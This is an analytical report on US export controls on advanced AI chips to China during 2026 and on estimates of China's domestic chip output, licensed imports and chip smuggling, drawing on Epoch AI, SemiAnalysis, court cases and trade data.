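On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put President Trump's decision on the H200 into effect with a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule moved license applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau's earlier thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth.

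| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy for exports from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case, with conditions |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case, with conditions |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case, with conditions |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limits are just high enough to admit AMD's MI325X, which suggests that officials chose the chips first and drew the thresholds around them.

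Under the conditions, shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

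Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before going to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. The tariff is probably easier to defend legally than the H20 arrangement, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Tang and Tran doubt that officials can check what happens to the chips once they are in China, where buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the cap would permit just under a million H200s. None of those sales is guaranteed, because each is reviewed case by case and Beijing can refuse to let the chips in.

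The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. A Chinese developer could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Guizhou than for one in Malaysia. That would be counterproductive if the aim is to keep the chips where American officials can inspect them.

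### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies into a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters asked whether BIS had also stopped enforcing that requirement.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if that company is outside China. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises sellers to check who ultimately owns each customer. BIS also told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the term.

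The guidance dealt with who buys the chips. It did not stop a Malaysian company from buying them legally and renting them to a Chinese developer.

### Remote access

BIS closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to compute for companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS promises to review applications case by case, so renting compute to Chinese developers is still possible in principle.

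The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. For H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The B300 needs more care. On its 8-bit rating of about 5,000 trillion operations per second, it would score 40,000 and the limit would be 300 chips. But it is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers, which gives the higher score that BIS uses:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a data centre would reach the limit with fewer than three racks.

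This is far too little to train a frontier model quickly. The hypothetical training run that took 10,000 H100s about three weeks would take 760 of them about nine months. But 760 H100s are still useful for experiments or for serving a small model to users.

A Chinese developer might try to avoid the limit by renting just under it in several places. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS therefore counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system. Unconnected sites remain a weak point. Tang and Tran had warned in February that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Splitting is slow and awkward for training one large model, but fairly easy for serving users.

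A data centre operator that bought chips to serve local businesses also needs a licence before it provides more than the threshold to Chinese companies. The rule covers chips built into foreign-made servers too. US rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but BIS removed that exemption here.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS wrote that those without a licence would "face future export restrictions", so the main threat to a foreign operator is losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

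BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. Several big Chinese internet companies run such systems, and the same chips can also train language models, so inspectors will have to know how a customer uses the chips as well as who the customer is.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS thinks companies in these five countries are more likely than usual to pass chips on to forbidden buyers. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions, so an American cloud company can keep building data centres there. The limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to data centres "wherever located".

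BIS also made the foundry checks of January 2025 harder to satisfy for chip designers in countries under licence requirements. Without this change, a company that could not buy or rent Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and had an advanced foundry abroad make them.

The rule followed a public argument within the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict the company, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. BIS normally writes export controls itself, but it then announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

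### Bills in Congress

BIS based the remote-access rule on the movement and use of chips because its authority to regulate computing services is less clear under current law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would explicitly give BIS that authority. The bill could matter most for chips inside the United States, which foreign customers can use remotely without anyone exporting them.

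Three other proposals, the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, are further along because negotiators have put them in the annual defence bill (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. On 9 December the bill still needed final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

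The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, making it harder to quietly reverse a restriction, as happened with the H20. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. In 2024, BIS largely left such restrictions to those allies.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) is aimed at smuggling. Senators introduced it on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced the House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the record copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination.

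The department could choose the method. A July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and location checks. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, given the speed of signals in optical fibre. A server in Singapore could use such a reply to confirm that a chip was not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler could not make the chip seem closer than it is, because he can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster.

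Tang and Tran report that early versions locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, which could cause false alarms near borders. Nvidia already has software that can identify the country where some of its newer chips are running. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal background, points out in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An operator that knew the date could move its chips back before the audit.

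## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

China makes AI chips, but it is unlikely to come close to matching the American supply before 2030. Its factories fit fewer transistors on each chip than TSMC's do, lose more chips to defects and are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Optimists say that Chinese tools, memory and software are improving quickly, and that Huawei's chips already handle some commercial work well.

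### Transistors without EUV machines

Transistor density limits each chip's computing power, because a chip with more transistors can do more arithmetic at once. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

SMIC is improving. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with its N+3 process found further gains in density but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will stay at roughly the 5 nm class until then. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm one by 2029, so its chips should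 stay about twice as dense as SMIC's.

### Yield and factory capacity

Yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, so it limits how many chips a factory can make. If defects fall at random, a simple approximation is

yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, the formula gives a yield of about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. It gives 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of each of the two in its successor, the Ascend 950.

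Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more working ones from SMIC. In this example, shrinking them nearly doubles the share of each wafer that ends up in working dies, but each chip has 40% less silicon. Poor yield can therefore reduce the performance of each chip as well as the number produced.

Outsiders have only rough figures for SMIC's yields. An Asia Society commentary favouring tighter controls cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many working chips. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working chip would cost more than four times as much as one of TSMC's.

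SMIC's customers also have to share its most advanced lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this a more immediate problem than chip design. SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raising its prices, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. But in 2025 Huawei was building three chip plants that together would be able to make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time, according to a Financial Times report cited by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

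### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit for now. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies it as Huawei's bottleneck. McGuire cites the firm's estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million logic dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips with two dies each, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it would not have enough memory.

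Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is 800,000 finished chips. Huawei got around the shortage by using smuggled memory and a stockpile of foreign HBM that Chinese firms built up before the US controls of December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT, China's main memory maker, will then have to supply much more. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best foreign memory, so it limits the speed of each chip as well as the number Huawei can finish.

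Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second and is probably a cheaper type similar to that in phones. Huawei designed this version for prefill (processing the request), which depends less on memory speed. The 950DT uses scarce HBM that moves 4 terabytes per second, which suits decode (generating the reply). Making both versions lets Huawei sell far more chips, but about half of its 2026 output will be poorly suited to writing long answers.

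### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI adds up Huawei's likely chip production by source of memory. The last column below converts each chip count to H100 equivalents, at about 0.5 of an H100 for each 950 and 0.76 for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
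| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The chips come to 1.5 million, the same number that Huawei expects to ship according to the Wall Street Journal. Their computing power comes to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s. The gap is therefore

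(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 26

where 3.9 and 0.59 are the average H100-equivalents per chip for Nvidia and Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, round this to 25. They describe it as a quarter of the chips, each with a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300.

Huawei's 950 is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI rates the 950 at 2,000 trillion operations per second and the B300 at 13,500 trillion. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about five times as fast. Nvidia's average chip is still nearly seven times as powerful as Huawei's, because Nvidia is also shipping the much faster Rubin.

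The number of smuggled parts is very uncertain, but even at the top of Epoch AI's range Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger. The gap in value for money is smaller, at least for some work. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters most in decode.

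### Why the new chip rates below the old one

Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half an H100 and the older 910C higher, at 0.76, partly because the two ratings use different number formats. The 950 can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half of the H100's 1,979 trillion. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the 910C can do about 750 trillion operations per second and the H100 can do 989 trillion.

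TPP, the score in the US rules, puts the two on the same scale:

Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

Ascend 910C: 750 × 16 = 12,000

The new 950 has less raw power by this measure, mainly because its dies are much smaller. But it may still be about a third faster than the 910C when working with 8-bit numbers, since the 910C gains nothing from the shorter format. The 950 can also use 4-bit numbers, which double its speed again.

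McGuire noticed the drop when Huawei published its plans in 2025. He suggested that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips, and that most or even all of the older ones contained dies that TSMC had made illicitly. He reported that TSMC made nearly three million of these dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI also says that many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and that the 950 will depend much more on SMIC. If this is right, the 950 is a better guide than the 910C to what China can make for itself.

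### The Council on Foreign Relations' projections

McGuire made his own forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, with a median case and an aggressive one:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | about 10.1 million |
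| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027, even though Huawei makes many more chips, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip, then five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips in 2025 matches McGuire's aggressive case, which he described as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is halfway between his two cases. McGuire therefore seems to have underestimated how many chips Huawei could finish, though he was close on its share of computing power. The two studies are not fully independent, since both rely on the companies' roadmaps and on SemiAnalysis.

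Huawei has also moved faster than McGuire expected. In September 2025 it scheduled the Ascend 960 for late 2027 (Caixin Global, 2025). McGuire said it would be the first Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200. A year later, the state-run Global Times reported that Huawei said the 960DT version would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

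### How Huawei tries to compensate

Huawei originally planned to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. It now aims for about a sevenfold increase in total, according to Somala and Bye. Very little of that gain can come from denser transistors.

One way for China to make more powerful AI chips is to put more silicon into each package, with larger dies or more of them. But larger dies are more likely to have a defect. Packages with more dies and memory stacks also have more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more good parts in the same package. Nvidia is also putting more silicon into each package, with better manufacturing. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

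A chip can also do more operations per second with the same silicon if it uses numbers with fewer bits. The extra speed helps only with calculations that tolerate less precise numbers, and Nvidia's chips have the same feature.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors, and reports that its first stacked processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. China has long experience in chip packaging, and it can still buy most of the machines that bond the layers together.

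Stacking is harder with big, hot AI chips than with small, cool phone chips. A two-layer stack works only if both dies do, so if 70% of phone dies are good, about half of the stacks will be. If only 12% of large AI dies are good, fewer than 2% of stacks will be. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing dies and bonding only the good ones, but it would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 from a phone processor. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack 1.6 nm-class logic in 2028, which would give it nearly four times the transistors for the same footprint.

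Huawei is most competitive in linking chips into large systems. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192:

64 chips per rack × 16 racks per pod × 8 pods = 8,192

At this size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data sent to the far end of the system must cross several shared links, which can become congested. Software must therefore keep most communication between nearby chips. The system also needs more power and has far more parts that can fail.

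Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They have many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over many weak chips gives each chip less to hold and compute, and the messages between chips are tiny. It is hard to judge how well the SuperPoD will perform on other kinds of work, because Huawei hasn't published the most important network measurements.

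### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Somala and Bye, who took the faster roadmap into account, put the gap at about four years in both chip performance and total output. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, should be the 970, which Huawei originally scheduled for late 2028.

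The main bottleneck is likely to change over this period. Epoch AI works out what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out foreign parts and the cheaper memory in the 950PR. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the first ratio falls to 11 and the second rises to 9:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

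China would thus solve much of its memory shortage, but weak chips would hold it back. On this basis, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could buy at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

In an optimistic case, with 18 times as much HBM production as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China could therefore have a large supply of its own chips even if it falls short of Nvidia for years.

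### The data centre at Horinger

One of China's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where electricity is plentiful, shows how much computing power Huawei's chip supply provides in practice. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the centre's computing power from satellite images and public records.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building's cooling equipment is a good clue to how much power it can supply to them. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs. The northern part of the site had few of them and probably holds ordinary servers. Four buildings in the west and south had enough to cool 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Some images showed signs that buildings were running: coloured ghost images left by moving fans, and vapour rising from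 a cooling tower. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were in use and that the last would open by December 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts and expects 216 when the fourth opens. The total is below 286 mainly because only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied:

286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

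Horinger has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. Even at the top of the interval, it would have only about 12%. A mistake about the type of chip could affect this comparison more than the width of the interval does.

Horinger is probably among China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, one of them also Huawei's. Another building, designed for 100,000 Ascend 950s, should bring Horinger to about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now. But China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, so comparing the largest sites is a poor way to compare the two countries' totals.

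### Other chipmakers, tools and memory

China has other AI chip suppliers besides Huawei. At least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, has published results in which its new chip beats the H200 on selected measures.

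These companies add less computing power than one might expect from how many there are. McGuire calculates that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips, its sales goal for 2026, would have only 12% of the computing power of Huawei's 2025 output under his aggressive estimate. A test chosen by the company that makes a chip is weak evidence of the chip's general performance. Most importantly, the designers compete for the same factory lines and memory, so a new designer may take supply from Huawei without adding much to the national total.

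Progress in chipmaking tools could raise that total. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. They supply about 40% of the machines for etching circuits and depositing thin films. CSIS says the gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chips, but the companies can use the money and experience to work on tools that are harder to make.

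Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. This is the development most likely to prove the forecasts wrong. But the prototype is far from a machine that can print wafers quickly and reliably all day, and SMIC would need many such machines.

China's memory chips are improving too. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of memory and two new low-power chips. Similar memory could go into chips like the 950PR, though these products are not HBM.

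SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and its co-chief executive credited AI-related demand (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The products he named were power, controller and specialty memory chips, so the results don't show that SMIC is making many more AI processors.

Demand for AI chips in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. In September 2026 the company therefore shelved plans to sell its chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

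### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

The best evidence that Huawei's chips can do demanding commercial work came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek announced that Ascend 950 chips were handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It also released the software it uses to run the model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures for a two-hour period in which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of the replies began within 277 milliseconds, and each reply then came at about 138 tokens per second, which is fast enough for nearly any chatbot.

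The quick start owes a lot to caching, which means storing earlier calculations and reusing them. In this period DeepSeek could reuse 97.2% of the input, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article from China's official science newspaper. That left an average of

98,000 × 0.028 ≈ 2,700 tokens

to process from scratch. Caching is normal good engineering, and people who use AI agents often send the same long text again and again. But the figures don't tell us how quickly the system would read 98,000 new tokens. They also come from DeepSeek itself, which has not released every part of the system.

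DeepSeek also said that each card earned 118 yuan (about $16) an hour at off-peak prices (叶 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). At that rate, a card that cost $20,000 would earn back its price in less than two months of constant use, before the cost of electricity, networking and staff. A chip much weaker than Nvidia's can still be worth buying when demand for computing power exceeds supply.

Other Chinese companies can now build on this work. Developers had tuned most of their inference software for Nvidia's CUDA, and adapting it to Ascend was slow and brought little reward (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Epoch AI thinks such cooperation could improve the performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, because developers find faults under heavy use and Huawei can fix them or design the next chip around them.

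Training is harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Even chips that only run finished models can help with training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told the science newspaper that moving users' requests to Chinese chips would free some more advanced chips for developing new models.

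## How much foreign computing power do Chinese developers get, and what does it all add up to?

Chinese developers get about two-thirds of their computing power from foreign chips. They buy some with US licences, get others through smugglers, and rent the rest in data centres abroad. Foreign and Chinese-made chips together gave them the equivalent of roughly 2.8 million H100s around the end of 2025, or about 14% of the world total. The US has from 5 to more than 12 times as much computing power as China, depending on whether one counts the chips Chinese companies own, the chips inside China or all the chips Chinese companies can use.

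### Licensed sales

Before H200 sales began, China had legally bought foreign chips with the computing power of about 460,000 H100s, according to ChinaTalk, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of this came from about 1.5 million H20s. The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable of the estimates for foreign chips, because the sellers are public companies whose financial reports show roughly what they sold.

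The H200 and AMD's MI325X could have tripled that total. By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had applied to sell, according to government records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD through subsidiaries. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, and an MI325X about 1.3 times as much, so the approved chips would add between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

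Few of the H200 chips approved for sale to China have reached data centres there. The records list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was including Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

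By then Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington. The Chinese government grants its own import licences case by case, and most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice that means Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run so many chips (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Tom's Hardware).

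| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that companies applied to sell | 3.4 million |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved by May 2026 | over 879,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s reportedly delivered to Chinese internet companies | roughly 10,000 each for several companies |

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters for the Hong Kong figure. The figure is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, because nearly all of those chips would have had to arrive after July or outside the licensing system. Nvidia has also said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. But if the stockpile is real, Beijing could increase the computing power inside China by about a third just by letting the chips across the border.

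### Smuggling estimates from court cases and dealers

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses these two steps to make two estimates. The first starts from allegations in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025:

smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

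The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the estimate varies eightfold across that range.

The second estimate starts with the dealers in China, where reselling restricted chips is legal:

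smuggled chips ≈ number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share sold through dealers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 smuggled chips. It thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts about 159,000 of these in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when smugglers began moving Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in large numbers.

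Other estimates are lower but within that range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, or 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI used parts of it for its dealer estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

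Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. That is about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment says servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips in the case did. No court has yet ruled on the charges. Guilty pleas provide firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. The Hao Global case, for example, involved 1,776 H100s.

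The shipments that researchers or customs officers have traced are smaller still. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In October 2026 Malaysia reported stopping AI servers worth $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

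These cases are good evidence of how smugglers work, but they are little help in estimating the total. Some of the chips may also not stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies offering to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong.

### Smuggling estimates from trade data

Customs records may reveal undetected smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the $3.2 billion difference as a possible measure of smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

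SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm, has a much higher figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They don't convert this into computing power, but a rough conversion is possible. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts when one includes its share of the server, network and cooling:

1.5 million kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 million H100s

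Blackwell chips do more work for each watt, so if all the chips were Blackwells the total would be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents.

Much of the firm's evidence is private. In the public data, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. But China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a legal server that passes through a third country would also add to the gap.

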